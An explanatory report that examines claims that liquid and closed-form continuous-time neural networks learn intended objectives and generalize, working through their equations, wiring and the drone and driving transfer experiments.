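# Compact continuous-time neural networks and the generalization of learned objectives

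## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Liquid neural networks are small neural networks for data that arrives over time, such as the frames of a video. Their internal state follows a differential equation, or a formula that approximates the equation's solution. Researchers in Vienna and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed them, drawing on the nervous system of a worm. In April 2023 an MIT group reported that such networks, trained on a human pilot's flights in a forest, could steer a drone to a red camping chair on a campus lawn and on a brick patio, where they had not been trained. The group's paper, *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks* (Chahine, Hasani and colleagues, 2023), says that the liquid controllers learned to "drop irrelevant features" and that robustness at this level was "exclusive to liquid networks" among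 the designs compared.

If that is right, it matters for more than drones. Neural networks often do well in training by relying on features that happen to correlate with the right answer, and then go wrong when the correlation ends. A type of network whose architecture avoided this would be useful in any system that must pursue the goal its designers intended.

### The terms, with the drone as the example

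A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. Training gradually changes the parameters until the function's outputs match a set of examples. The drone's controller consists of two networks joined end to end. A convolutional front end, the standard kind of network for images, takes a camera frame of 144 by 256 pixels and reduces it to 128 numbers. A recurrent module takes those numbers and outputs velocity commands for moving forward or back, moving up or down, and turning left or right. Chahine and colleagues used the same front-end design throughout and varied the recurrent module.

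A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. The memory is a list of numbers, the hidden state, and at every step the network computes a new state from the old one and the latest input:

h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t)),

where x(t) is the input at step t, h(t) the hidden state, and F the function that training shapes. The drone needs the memory because a single frame does not show how fast the view is changing, and because a branch may hide the chair for a moment. Vorbach, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks*, found that simulated drones without any memory mostly failed once something blocked their view of the target.

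The two usual kinds of recurrent network are the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU). An LSTM has a memory cell with gates, which are learned factors between 0 and 1 that set how much old content stays, how much new content enters and how much reaches the output. A GRU works in much the same way, with fewer gates and no separate memory cell. In both, the state jumps to a new value each time an input arrives, whereas in a liquid network it changes continuously, and each neuron's response speed depends on the current input and state. *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (2025), a comparison of liquid and ordinary recurrent networks, describes this as neurons adjusting their response time or "memory span". A neuron can react quickly when the scene changes and average over a longer period when the scene is steady.

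In a liquid network's equations, the parameters stay fixed once training ends, but the response speed they produce varies with each new input. This variation is easy to misread as learning in flight. MIT News' *Drones navigate unseen environments with liquid neural networks* (2023) described the parameters themselves as able to change over time, unlike those of networks that learn only during training.

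The drone's controllers learned by imitation learning, which trains a controller to reproduce recorded expert actions. A pilot flew the drone towards various objects while a computer stored the camera frames and the pilot's commands. Training then reduced the average squared difference between the network's commands and the pilot's. Nobody labelled the target or drew a box around it. The researchers also added artificial sequences, made by cropping still images so that the target moved to the centre and grew, but these too consisted only of frames paired with commands. The data therefore reflected the pilot's intended destination only through the frames and commands. Several destinations, or rules that involve no destination, might account for the same data.

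An open-loop test of a network trained on such data feeds it recorded frames and compares its commands with the pilot's. The commands don't affect what the network sees next, because the next frame also comes from the recording. In a closed-loop test, the network flies, and its actions determine what it sees next. This is much harder because small errors can compound. A network that drifts slightly to the left gets a view that the pilot never recorded, responds to it a little worse, and drifts further. A good open-loop score is therefore little guarantee of good closed-loop performance. In the driving experiments of Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, an LSTM achieved the best score on recorded data but failed to drive properly when the researchers disturbed its input.

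Flying over a city lawn is a different test from flying in a closed loop among the trees where the pilot flew, because it involves a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Inputs after such a shift are called "out of distribution". The lawn added buildings, windows and large reflective metal structures to the frame, and the patio replaced nearly all the greenery with brick, but the chair and the task of flying to it stayed the same. Researchers call success in such a place "zero-shot" transfer when the network has had no further training there.

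A shift of this kind does damage when a controller depends on a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but is not what the designer meant and may stop predicting it later. MIT News' *These neural networks know what they're doing* (2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that keeps its lane by watching the bushes at the side of the road. Suppose the chair was the only red object in every one of the drone's training flights. "Fly to the red thing" and "fly to the chair" would then produce identical commands, and more flights like these could never show which rule the controller had learned. Flights on the patio could, because the experimenters set out other chairs there, some of them red.

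Chahine and colleagues also discuss a spurious cue specific to imitation learning. Forward flight makes the view expand from frame to frame, so in the pilot's recordings an expanding view goes with a forward command. A network could learn to command forward flight whenever the view expands. That rule would match the recordings rather well, but it reverses cause and effect. It would not make a drone hovering in front of the chair start moving forward, because the drone's view would not be expanding.

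Training data alone doesn't determine which of these rules a network will learn, since all of them fit. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner more likely to reach one solution than others that fit the training data equally well. It can come from the training procedure or from the architecture, the way the network is built. Convolutional layers, for example, apply the same small filters everywhere in an image, so a network that has learned to detect a chair on the left can more easily detect one on the right. Chahine and colleagues propose that a liquid recurrent module imposes an inductive bias on the front end it is attached to. The two parts train together, and the corrections that adjust the front end pass back through the recurrent module first. A different module passes back different corrections, so the front end's image filters may turn out different even though their design is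 the same.

### How the claim developed

The work began with *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a soil nematode with 302 neurons and about 8,000 connections between them. Biologists have worked out what many of its circuits do. In *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed to Learn Simple Robotic Control?*, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018) took the circuit that makes the worm move forward or backward when someone taps its dish. They kept the wiring and searched for new settings of the neurons and synapses until the circuit could balance a simulated pendulum and park a real rover. They called the result a neuronal circuit policy, where "policy" means a rule that turns observations into actions. They also trained randomly wired circuits of the same size, which did worse, suggesting from the beginning that the structure itself might provide the advantage.

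Two years later, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020) replaced the specific circuit with a general type of neuron. *Liquid Time-constant Networks* introduced the liquid time-constant network (LTC), a recurrent network defined by a differential equation in which each neuron's speed depends on the current input and state. They called it only "loosely inspired by biology" and tested it on time-series prediction. They also remarked in passing that their equation resembles a dynamic causal model, and much of the later discussion of causality rests on that resemblance. A dynamic causal model is a kind of equation that neuroscientists fit to brain scans to estimate how regions of the brain influence one another.

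The claim about attention dates from October 2020, when Lechner and colleagues published a lane-keeping controller for a car. It had 19 LTC neurons and 253 synapses, and took 32 features from a convolutional front end. The team reused the old abbreviation NCP, and "neural circuit policy" now meant a sparsely wired four-layer controller, usually made of LTC neurons. To see what influenced the steering, they computed saliency maps, images that mark the parts of the input to which a method assigns the most influence on the network. In IST Austria's press release *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), Hasani said that the networks focus on the curbside and the horizon, and that this is "unique among artificial intelligence systems". Lechner called the networks' resistance to noisy images "a direct consequence of the novel neural model and the architecture".

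Two preprints followed in June 2021, ten days apart. In one, Vorbach and colleagues moved from cars to simulated drones that had to find a red cube. They also argued mathematically that LTC networks are dynamic causal models and can therefore learn the causal structure of a task. Hasani went further in the MIT News article that October. He said that NCPs were the only system tested that could "actually learn the behavior we intend the system to learn", and that the results showed "how causality can emerge from the choice of a neural network".

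The other preprint, Hasani and colleagues' *Closed-form Continuous-time Neural Models* (2021), dealt with speed. A computer has to solve an LTC's differential equation numerically, in many small steps, which makes the network slow to train and run. The closed-form continuous-time network (CfC) replaces the solver with a formula that approximates the solution. The journal version, *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2022), reported speed-ups of one to five orders of magnitude over networks that need a solver. It also reported that when CfCs were tested on lane-keeping under heavy noise, their attention stayed as steady as that of NCPs, which extended the claims made for the differential equation to its approximation.

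The public claims were strongest in 2023, when the networks flew a real drone. According to the MIT News article on the flights, the networks capture the causal structure of a task, understand the task and ignore irrelevant features. Alessio Lomuscio, a professor of AI safety at Imperial College London who was not part of the group, was more cautious in the same article. He called the performance remarkable but made its importance conditional on whether "these results are confirmed in other experiments".

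The claim has since spread to other fields. *Liquid Neural Networks* (2025), an overview for telecommunications engineers, credits LTC networks with exceptional generalizability and proposes them for communication between vehicles. *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (June 2026) lists continuous-time networks among the architectures researchers have used to embed causal representations in navigation systems. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), a survey, traces the family's development from LTC and CfC networks to the much larger Liquid Foundation Models, whose second generation runs from 350 million to 8.3 billion parameters. But the driving and flying experiments used only the small controllers.

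### The argument in six steps

Put together, these statements suggest an argument that the developers do not set out in full anywhere. It goes roughly like this:

1. Liquid networks transfer better. After a distribution shift they complete their task more often than other recurrent networks do.
2. The architecture is the reason.
3. The architecture works by capturing causes: the network picks up what makes an action right, and not what merely accompanies it.
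4. The networks attend to what matters for the task.
5. Therefore they learn the intended objective rather than a proxy, an objective that leads to the same behaviour in training but differs from the one the designer meant.
6. Therefore the choice of architecture can reduce a learner's reliance on spurious cues.

The developers assert the first four in roughly these words. Hasani's remark about learning the intended behaviour comes close to the fifth, and his remark about the choice of a neural network hints at the sixth. The fifth connects the drones to AI safety researchers' worry about goal misgeneralization, where a system still acts competently after a shift but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

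Each of these statements can be true while the next one is false. Liquid networks could transfer better because their training settings happened to suit the task, or because the one trained copy that flew was unusually good by chance, rather than because of their architecture. The architecture could also improve transfer without helping the network learn causes. For instance, a neuron that responds slowly smooths out flicker and glare, which might help a drone in strong sunlight whether or not the network has learned what causes what.

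The word "causal" may also describe the form of the network's equations, in which inputs act on the state in a particular way. A controller with equations of that form could still rely on the trees. Nor does attention to the chair show which objective the controller has learned. "Fly to the chair" and "fly to the red thing" pick out the same pixels as long as the chair is the only red thing in view, so a saliency map could look perfect under either rule.

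Finally, even if a network learned exactly the right objective in one task from one pilot's recordings, designers might not be able to count on the same result elsewhere, because other data could contain spurious cues that the same architecture readily learns. The last statement in the chain could still be true if an earlier one failed, since some architectures might curb spurious cues through a mechanism unrelated to liquid neurons.

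## How liquid and closed-form continuous-time networks work

We need to know what a liquid network adds to an ordinary recurrent network before we can credit its architecture with anything. The additions are small enough to work through for a single neuron with a calculator.

### From the leaky neuron to the LTC

The usual continuous-time recurrent network consists of leaky neurons, each of which obeys

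dx/dt = −x/τ + f.

Here x is the neuron's state, a single number, and dx/dt is the rate at which it changes. The drive, f, is the output of a small neural network that takes in the current input, I, and the states of the other neurons. Training adjusts this network's weights. The term −x/τ is a leak that pulls the state back towards zero. The time constant, τ, sets how slowly the neuron responds and doesn't change with the input. If the drive holds steady, the state moves towards τf, where leak and drive cancel, and covers about 63% of the remaining distance in each period of length τ. A neuron with a small τ therefore follows the input closely, while one with a large τ averages over a long stretch of it.

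Hasani and colleagues changed how the drive acts. In the LTC they replaced f with f·(A − x), where A is another constant that training sets. The idea comes from biology. The current through a real synapse depends on the gap between the cell's voltage and a fixed level called the reversal potential, and it stops when the voltage gets there. A is the artificial neuron's reversal potential. Putting the new drive into the leaky equation and collecting the terms in x gives

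dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)·x + f·A.

The drive now appears twice. In the last term it pushes the state as before, scaled by A, but it also adds to the leak. With a steady f, the neuron behaves like a leaky neuron with

effective time constant = τ / (1 + τf),
resting value = τfA / (1 + τf).

A stronger drive therefore makes the neuron respond faster and shifts its resting value. The varying time constant had already appeared in *Liquid Time-constant Recurrent Neural Networks as Universal Approximators* (2018), which took it from models of roundworm and leech nervous systems. The word "liquid" refers only to this varying time constant, as the definition in *Liquid Gated Attention* (2026) makes explicit.

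Take one neuron with τ = 1 and A = 1 and compare it with a leaky neuron that has the same τ.

| Drive f | Leaky neuron: time constant | Leaky neuron: resting value | LTC neuron: time constant | LTC neuron: resting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Suppose f jumps from 0.5 to 4 because an object has come into view. The LTC neuron rises from 0.33 towards 0.8 and covers 95% of the distance in about 0.6 time units. When f drops back to 0.5, the neuron takes about 2 units to cover 95% of the distance back. The leaky neuron takes about 3 units in either direction.

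With a single synapse, one number sets both the speed and the resting value, so this neuron is fast only when its resting value is high. With several synapses, the two can vary separately, because each synapse has its own drive and its own A. For example, the neuron could have two synapses, both with a drive of 2, one with A = 1 and the other with A = −1. The two drives add up in the leak, so the time constant is 0.2 again, but the synapses' pushes cancel, so the resting value is 0.

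### Bounds and the need for a solver

Hasani and colleagues proved that a neuron's effective time constant always lies between τ/(1 + τW) and τ, where W is the largest value its drive can reach. They also proved that its state always lies within the range from the smallest to the largest A among its synapses, extended to include zero if necessary. In the example neuron, the factor A − x is zero at x = 1, so only the leak acts, and it pulls the state down. At x = 0 there is no leak, and the drive can only push the state up. The state therefore stays between 0 and 1 however large the input gets, whereas the leaky neuron went to 4.

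The proofs assume that f is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that never goes below zero. The same paper also gives tanh, which can be negative, as a possible choice for f. If f falls below −1/τ, the leak changes sign and the state diverges instead of settling, so the guarantee holds only for the sigmoid version.

For a robot, this bound on the state is a useful safety property because a sensor fault can't make the state grow without limit, but it doesn't affect where the robot goes. LSTMs, the main rival to liquid networks, have a similar bound. Their hidden state stays between −1 and 1 because its last operation multiplies a tanh by a gate. The paper also proves that LTCs are universal approximators, which means they can imitate a very wide class of behaviour if they have enough neurons. This doesn't determine the choice of goal either, since such a network can represent "fly to the red thing"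 as well as "fly to the chair".

The formula that gave the resting values above applies only when the drive is steady. In a network, each neuron's drive depends on the changing states of other neurons, which may in turn depend on that neuron. No exact formula exists for the general case, so the LTC needs a numerical solver.

The simplest solver works out the current rate of change and assumes that it will hold for the whole step. Start the example neuron at x = 0 with f = 4 and use steps of 0.5. The state goes to 2, then to −1, then to 3.5, and swings ever wider around the true resting value of 0.8. Steps shorter than 0.4 would cure this. But a network contains fast and slow neurons together, and the fastest one dictates the step for all of them. Mathematicians call such equations stiff. Hasani and colleagues wrote a solver for the LTC that stays stable with long steps:

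new x = (x + Δt·f·A) / (1 + Δt·(1/τ + f)),

where Δt is the length of the step. The same start now gives 0.57, 0.73 and 0.78. That is somewhat behind the exact curve, which has already reached 0.73 after the first step, but it heads to the right place. The network repeats this update several times for every input it receives, and training has to keep all the intermediate states in memory, which is where the slowness comes from.

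### The closed-form network

A CfC does without the solver. The derivation that Hasani and colleagues gave in 2022 begins with a single LTC neuron that has one input and no connection to itself. They then changed the equation, replacing f·A with (1/τ + f)·A. This makes it symmetrical,

dx/dt = (1/τ + f)·(A − x),

and an equation of this form has a known solution. If the state starts at x(0), then

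x(t) = A + (x(0) − A)·e^(−t/τ − F(t)),

where F(t) is the total drive accumulated up to time t. That total depends on the whole history of the input. The authors approximated it by the current drive multiplied by t, and added a correction factor that also depends only on the current input.

With the extra constant, the state always ends up at A, and f affects only how fast it gets there. The example neuron would approach 1 whether f is 0.5 or 4, while the original LTC neuron settles at 0.33 or 0.8. *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks* concedes that the constant "may appear to profoundly alter the dynamics" and tests the formula by giving it the parameters of the trained 19-neuron driving network and replaying recorded drives. The formula's output matched that of the differential equation with a mean squared error of 0.006. This is reassuring, though the test covers only the output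 neuron of one network on one task.

They also proved that the error of the approximation never exceeds |x(0) − A|·e^(−t/τ), so it decays toward zero over time. The bound is weaker than it sounds because it measures the distance from the altered equation, not from the LTC. The proof also uses only the fact that the exact factor and its replacement both lie between 0 and 1, so many cruder formulas would satisfy the bound too. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* credits Cantini and colleagues with a recursive method that computes the LTC's own solution to any desired precision.

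In any case, the CfC that people train is not this formula. The exponential shrinks so fast that the training signal shrinks with it, and the authors made a series of changes to get round the problem. They replaced the exponential with a sigmoid, the correction factor with a neural network g, and the constant A with another neural network h. They then weighted h so that the two shares add up to one. The result is

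x(t) = σ(−f·t)·g + [1 − σ(−f·t)]·h.

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and here it gives each neuron its own gate. The networks f, g and h all take the previous state and the current input, and they share their first few layers. The time since the last observation is t. With t = 1, a neuron with f = 0.5 has a gate of 0.38, so its new state is 38% g and 62% h. With f = 4, the gate is 0.02 and the new state is almost entirely h. A larger f makes h take over sooner, and this control over timing is what remains of the liquid time constant.

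The CfC formula no longer solves the LTC's equation, even approximately. A solution has to equal the old state when no time has passed, but at t = 0 the CfC's gate is one half for any f, so the formula returns the average of g and h. The CfC is better understood as a separate network inspired by the LTC, which has to be evaluated on its own merits.

When predicting the motion of a simulated walking robot, the CfC took 0.08 minutes for one pass through the training data, compared with 0.78 for the LTC. Hasani and colleagues reported similar errors for the two, 0.643 for the CfC and 0.662 for the LTC. A version that kept to the derived formula had an error of 0.948, so the CfC's close match with the LTC on this task probably owes more to the changes made after the formula was derived than to the approximation itself. But when the task was to recognise human activities from smartphone sensors,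 the version closer to the formula did better, with 87.0% correct against 84.9% for the CfC.

### When frames arrive at equal intervals

The gate contains t because some data arrive irregularly. A patient's blood tests may be hours or days apart, and a network that accounts for the gap can give old information less weight when the gap is longer. *MTLiquid* (2026), a design for health monitoring, treats t as another input to the gate, so uneven gaps need no special handling.

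A camera is different. The one that recorded the training drives for the CfC driving tests delivered 30 frames a second, so the time between frames was always a thirtieth of a second. Suppose that the last layer of f multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds a constant b. Then

−f·t = (−tW)·(inputs) + (−tb).

If t never changes, −tW is just another set of weights and −tb another constant. Training can set them directly, and t drops out. What remains is

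h(t) = σ(F)·G + [1 − σ(F)]·H,

where h(t) is now the hidden state at step t, F is the gate's network with the constant absorbed, and G and H are two plain recurrent layers, each ending in a tanh. This is an ordinary gated recurrent network.

Tumma, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control*, write the CfC in exactly this way. They explain that a time constant belongs to a continuous-time system, and that in discrete time F should be read as "an adaptive gating mechanism". Lechner, Hasani and Daniela Rus co-wrote both this paper and the one that introduced the LTC in 2020. Tumma and colleagues add that if the gate stays at 1, the CfC becomes the simplest kind of recurrent network.

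For data whose timing doesn't matter, the CfC paper describes a slightly different procedure in which t takes evenly spaced values between two numbers the user picks beforehand. Those values don't depend on what the camera shows, so they give the network no information about the scene.

Unlike a GRU, a CfC has no direct way to copy its old state. A GRU mixes its unchanged old state with one new candidate, so it can hold a number for a long time by keeping its gate shut. A CfC mixes two new candidates, and the old state reaches each of them only through a tanh layer. Hasani and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that the training signal can fade over long sequences. They recommend the plain CfC for sequences of up to a couple of hundred steps and a version with an added LSTM-style memory for longer ones. Tumma and colleagues measured the fading in networks trained to play video games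 and found it considerably faster in CfCs than in LSTMs.

The LTC comes close to a gated network too once it runs on a computer. The solver's update can be rearranged as

new x = α·x + (1 − α)·(resting value), with α = 1 / (1 + Δt·(1/τ + f)).

The neuron's new state is a weighted average of its old state, with weight α, and the target value it is moving toward, with weight 1 − α. A GRU updates its state the same way, but it computes α and the target separately, while in the LTC a single drive sets both.

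Gated networks such as LSTMs and GRUs also resemble liquid networks. *Neuromodulation–inspired gated associative memory networks* describes their kind of gate as a control on the neuron's effective time constant. As the gate closes, the neuron slows down, and at zero it stops updating. The paper also cites a proof by Tallec and Ollivier that gates follow from requiring a network to handle inputs that are sped up or slowed down. LSTMs therefore had input-dependent response speed long before liquid networks were introduced. The LTC and the CfC offer a particular form of it. On evenly spaced video, any advantage of a CfC over an LSTM has to come from that form, or from the wiring, size or training, rather than from continuous time.

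### What changes after training

A liquid network doesn't learn in flight, even though MIT EECS's *Solving brain dynamics gives rise to flexible machine-learning models* calls CfCs "adaptable even after training". In the one-neuron example, only the drive differed between the two rows of the table, because the input changed, while τ, A and the weights inside f stayed the same. Resetting the network's state and replaying the same frames will therefore produce the same commands, however many hours the drone has flown in between.

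Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid AI for embodied robotics*, note that online learning, which updates the weights during use, is a separate mechanism and would need its own safeguards and tests. Without online learning, if training has left a drone with the rule "fly to the red thing", nothing that happens on the patio will correct that rule.

### Wiring, and what "19 neurons" counts

The equations don't specify which neurons connect to which. The neural circuit policy uses a wiring plan based on the worm's. Sensory neurons carry the features from the convolutional front end and connect to interneurons, which connect to command neurons, which connect to motor neurons. The state of the motor neurons is the controller's output. Each neuron connects to only a few neurons in the next layer, chosen at random before training. Only the command neurons also connect to one another, so signals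 can circulate among them.

The driving network in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* has 253 synapses, about a quarter of the 969 it would have if each of its 32 features and 19 neurons had a synapse onto all 19 neurons. One of the developers' main reasons for using so few connections was to make it practical to trace a signal from a feature to the steering wheel.

The 19 neurons include the interneurons, command neurons and motor neuron, but not the 32 sensory inputs or the front end. In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Lechner said the whole driving system has 75,000 trainable parameters. An LTC synapse has three or four parameters and each neuron has at least one more, so the recurrent module has roughly a thousand. Nearly 99% of the parameters are in the front end.

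An example in the developers' GitHub library has similar proportions. It places two convolutional layers and a 32-unit layer before the NCP, and the second convolutional layer alone has 51,264 parameters. Hasani and colleagues report about 4,000 parameters in the recurrent part of the CfC driving controllers. That is more than the NCP has, as one would expect, since the CfC design needs three networks (f, g and h) and the LTC needs one.

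"Compact" can thus refer to two different comparisons. Synced (2020), a technology news site, reported that the complete NCP system was 63 times smaller than the purely convolutional network in the same driving study. Most of that saving must lie in the image layers, since the recurrent module is a small part of the total. Synced also reported that the NCP's control network was 970 times sparser than the LSTM's, but a count of connections gives a much lower ratio. The study's LSTM had 64 cells, and if it received the same 32 features, its four sets of weights come to 4 × 64 × (32 + 64) = 24,576 connections, about 97 times the NCP's 253. The NCP's recurrent module is still very small, but an LSTM with the same kind of front end is also a small network, and the two complete controllers differ in size far less than their recurrent parts do.

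The count also matters for the claim about attention. A module of 19 neurons that receives 32 numbers has no direct access to the pixels, and the image filters that respond to a kerb or a chair are in the front end. The recurrent module can influence how those filters develop during training, and it can weigh the resulting features, but an image that seems to show the network's attention to the road largely shows what the front end computes.

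### Four properties under one label

Few networks in this field have all four features that the term "liquid network" tends to suggest: continuous time, a response speed that depends on the input, sparse wiring and small size. Liu and colleagues point out that wiring, state dynamics and the method of computing the update are separate design choices, which engineers can combine as they like. Size is another separate choice.

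| Network | Continuous time | Speed depends on input | Sparse wiring | Small recurrent part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky continuous-time network | yes | no | optional | optional |
| LSTM or GRU | no | yes, through gates | optional | optional |
| LTC | yes | yes | optional | optional |
| CfC, uneven time steps | time enters the gate | yes | optional | optional |
| CfC, equal time steps | no | yes, through the gate | optional | optional |
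| NCP of the 2020 driving study | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Continuous time is the easiest feature to isolate because other networks also have it. Chahine and colleagues tested two of these on their drone, the ODE-RNN and the GRU-ODE, which combine an ordinary recurrent network with a differential equation. If liquid networks outperform both, continuous time alone can't explain the liquid networks' advantage. A network doesn't have to be small to be called "liquid", since developers now apply the label to language models with billions of parameters. Small size may still contribute to the advantage, because a network with few parameters has less capacity to memorise its training data.

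Sparse wiring is also independent of the neuron model. The CfC's formula works with any pattern of connections, from full to sparse, and so does an LSTM's, as Tumma and colleagues showed by removing connections from both. Chahine and colleagues used the sparse four-layer wiring in both their CfC and their NCP, so both of their liquid controllers combined sparse wiring with a liquid neuron model. Replacing a fully connected LSTM of 64 cells with an NCP of 19 neurons changes the treatment of time, the form of the gate, the wiring and the size at once.

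## What the transfer experiments measured

The evidence that liquid networks transfer better comes mainly from three studies by the MIT group. In the first, simulated drones flew in bad weather. In the second, a real drone flew in unfamiliar places. In the third, controllers trained in a simulated room had to fly in the real room and then outdoors.

### Simulated drones in fog and rain

Vorbach and colleagues used AirSim, a photorealistic drone simulator from Microsoft. The expert was a program with access to the target's location. It mapped the obstacles with a simulated laser scanner, plotted a smooth path and followed it, always keeping the camera pointed at the target. The networks received only the camera images and were trained to predict which direction the expert moved next.

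In the simplest task, the drone had to reach a red cube less than 25 metres away. In the chasing task, the cube moved along a curved path of 20 to 30 metres. In the hiking task, the drone had to visit several cubes in turn, each on the surface of an obstacle and at least 10 metres from the others. All the training flights took place in clear weather, and the tests added fog and rain.

The experiments compared the NCP with an LSTM, two continuous-time networks (the ODE-RNN and the CT-GRU, a continuous-time version of the GRU) and a convolutional network (CNN) without memory. The four networks with memory, including the NCP, had the same front end and 32 recurrent neurons each. The table gives each success rate as a percentage of 50 flights.

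| Task and condition | NCP | LSTM | CT-GRU | ODE-RNN | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static target, clear | 48 | 24 | 40 | 18 | 36 |
| Static target, fog | 40 | 22 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Static target, light rain | 52 | 22 | 60 | 18 | 32 |
| Static target, heavy rain | 60 | 4 | 32 | 2 | 2 |
| Static target, view blocked at times | 32 | 20 | 28 | 24 | 4 |
| Chasing, clear | 78 | 66 | 38 | 52 | 50 |
| Chasing, fog | 52 | 62 | 36 | 42 | 42 |
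| Chasing, light rain | 84 | 56 | 48 | 62 | 54 |
| Chasing, heavy rain | 54 | 44 | 42 | 44 | 28 |
| Hiking, clear | 30 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The NCP has the highest success rate in eight of the ten rows, but some of these leads could be due to chance. With 50 flights per network, two rates near 50% have to differ by about 20 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The NCP beat the CT-GRU by only four flights, or 8 percentage points, on the static target in clear weather. Its lead in hiking is much more convincing, since it completed 15 of 50 runs and no other network completed more than two. Its lead over the LSTM on the static target in heavy rain is too, since it reached the target 30 times and the LSTM reached it twice.

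That row is also the oddest in the table, because the NCP did better in heavy rain than in the clear weather it had trained in, although Vorbach and colleagues write that every model's performance drops in high-intensity rain. The CT-GRU also rose, from 40% in clear weather to 60% in light rain, where it beat the NCP. Fog lowered every network's score on the static target, which counts against the idea that a red cube might stand out better against a scene greyed by rain, since fog should help in the same way. Chance could explain the NCP's 12-point rise, as well as the LSTM's 62% to 52% win in the chase through fog.

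Even in clear weather, the best controller missed a visible, stationary cube on more than half of its flights.

Before these flights, the team had scored the networks on recorded data, and the ranking by those scores barely agrees with the ranking in flight. The score runs from −1 (best) to 1. For hiking in the forest, the ODE-RNN scored −0.896 and the NCP only −0.676, but in flight the ODE-RNN completed 4% of its hikes and the NCP 30%. For chasing in the forest, the NCP had the worst recorded-data score of the four networks with memory. The NCP's gains in these tests therefore didn't come from copying the expert more closely on the expert's own flights.

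### A real drone in four places

For the 2023 study, Chahine and colleagues recorded a pilot flying a commercial quadcopter between five targets in a wood in summer, autumn and winter. The targets included a camping chair, a storage box and a radio-controlled car. The team kept the long recordings but also extracted each approach to a single target as a separate clip, because the intended task was ambiguous while the pilot looked for the next target. They varied brightness, contrast and saturation from sequence to sequence and added noise to every frame.

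The team cropped the artificial approach sequences from still images, and these sequences did more to define the task. Their commands were calculated by formula: the turn command was the target's horizontal distance from the centre in pixels, times 0.01, and the up-or-down command used the vertical distance in the same way. Between 20% and 35% of each sequence was still frames with a command of zero, to teach the drone to stop once it had centred the target.

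These sequences made the training set more than two and a half times as large. The networks never received a box around the target, but in most of their training data the correct command was a simple function of the target's position in the image, and all of the architectures had this help.

The team first trained each network on data from all five targets, combining the long recordings, the cut approaches and the artificial sequences. They then fine-tuned it on approaches to a single target, with new artificial sequences for that target, and flew these specialized controllers in the tests.

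In the tests, the target was a red camping chair about 10 metres from the drone and in view at the start. It appeared on the left, in the centre and on the right of the frame equally often. A flight succeeded if the drone got within 2 metres of the chair and kept it in the centre of the frame for 10 seconds. It failed if the chair left the frame and did not return, or if the drone took more than 30 seconds to arrive. The time limit covered the rare flights where the drone hovered indefinitely with the chair in sight.

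Each network flew 40 times in each of four places. The pilot had flown in the first, the Training Woods. For the Alternative Woods, the team moved the chair to a neighbouring spot with a different background. The Urban Lawn and the Urban Patio were on the MIT campus. On the patio, the team also set out other chairs of various sizes and colours, including red.

| Controller | Training Woods | Alternative Woods | Urban Lawn | Urban Patio |
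|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
| NCP | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| TCN | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The comparison between the CfC and the LSTM is the study's best evidence. In each of the two woods, the CfC succeeded on just one more flight than the LSTM. On the lawn, the CfC succeeded on 36 flights and the LSTM on 25, and on the patio they succeeded on 27 and 11. The controllers performed about equally well in the familiar woods but differed once the scenery changed, as expected if the CfC transfers better. Both campus gaps are too large to attribute to chance variation between flights.

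The NCP doesn't follow this pattern. It succeeded on every flight in the Training Woods, but its success rate fell 42.5 points on the lawn, compared with 20 for the LSTM. It finished with two fewer successful flights than the LSTM there. On the patio it was well ahead again, with 21 successes to the LSTM's 11. The paper's claim that only liquid networks are this robust therefore holds on the patio, but on the lawn it holds only for the CfC.

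The ODE-RNN and the GRU-ODE, which are also continuous-time networks, did worse than the LSTM on both campus sites, so continuous time alone cannot explain the liquid networks' advantage. The temporal convolutional network (TCN), which processes a fixed window of recent frames, reached the chair on only three of 40 flights in the woods where it had trained. Because it had barely learned the task, its scores of zero elsewhere are not evidence about transfer.

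The patio is the first test with distractor chairs, so a flight could fail by losing sight of the right chair or by going to a wrong one. The success rates don't distinguish between these failures. Chahine and colleagues mention that the LSTM tended either to fly away from the target or to choose another object, but they give no count of each.

### Longer distances, turned chairs and altered images

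In the range test, each network made ten flights from each distance in the Training Woods, with the chair in the shade. From 10 metres, the CfC, the NCP and the LSTM succeeded every time. From 20 metres, the CfC reached the chair on nine flights, the NCP on five and the ODE-RNN on one, while the LSTM lost the chair on all ten. From 30 metres, the CfC succeeded twice and the NCP once, and no other network succeeded.

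Ten flights is a small sample, and the table has at least one error, because it gives the TCN a 5% success rate from 10 metres, which is impossible with ten flights. Nine successes against none is still a large gap, but the test is rather specific. The scenery was the same as in training. At twice the distance the chair covers about a quarter as many pixels, so the test partly measures how small a chair the controller can still pick out.

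On the lawn, the team turned the chair by 90 and 180 degrees and, in a separate test, covered half of it with a black curtain. The CfC handled rotation best, with a success rate that stayed above 80%. At 90 degrees, the NCP lost around 40% of its earlier success rate and the LSTM lost half, which puts them at roughly 35% and 31%. At 180 degrees, the NCP returned close to its earlier rate, while the LSTM stayed at half.

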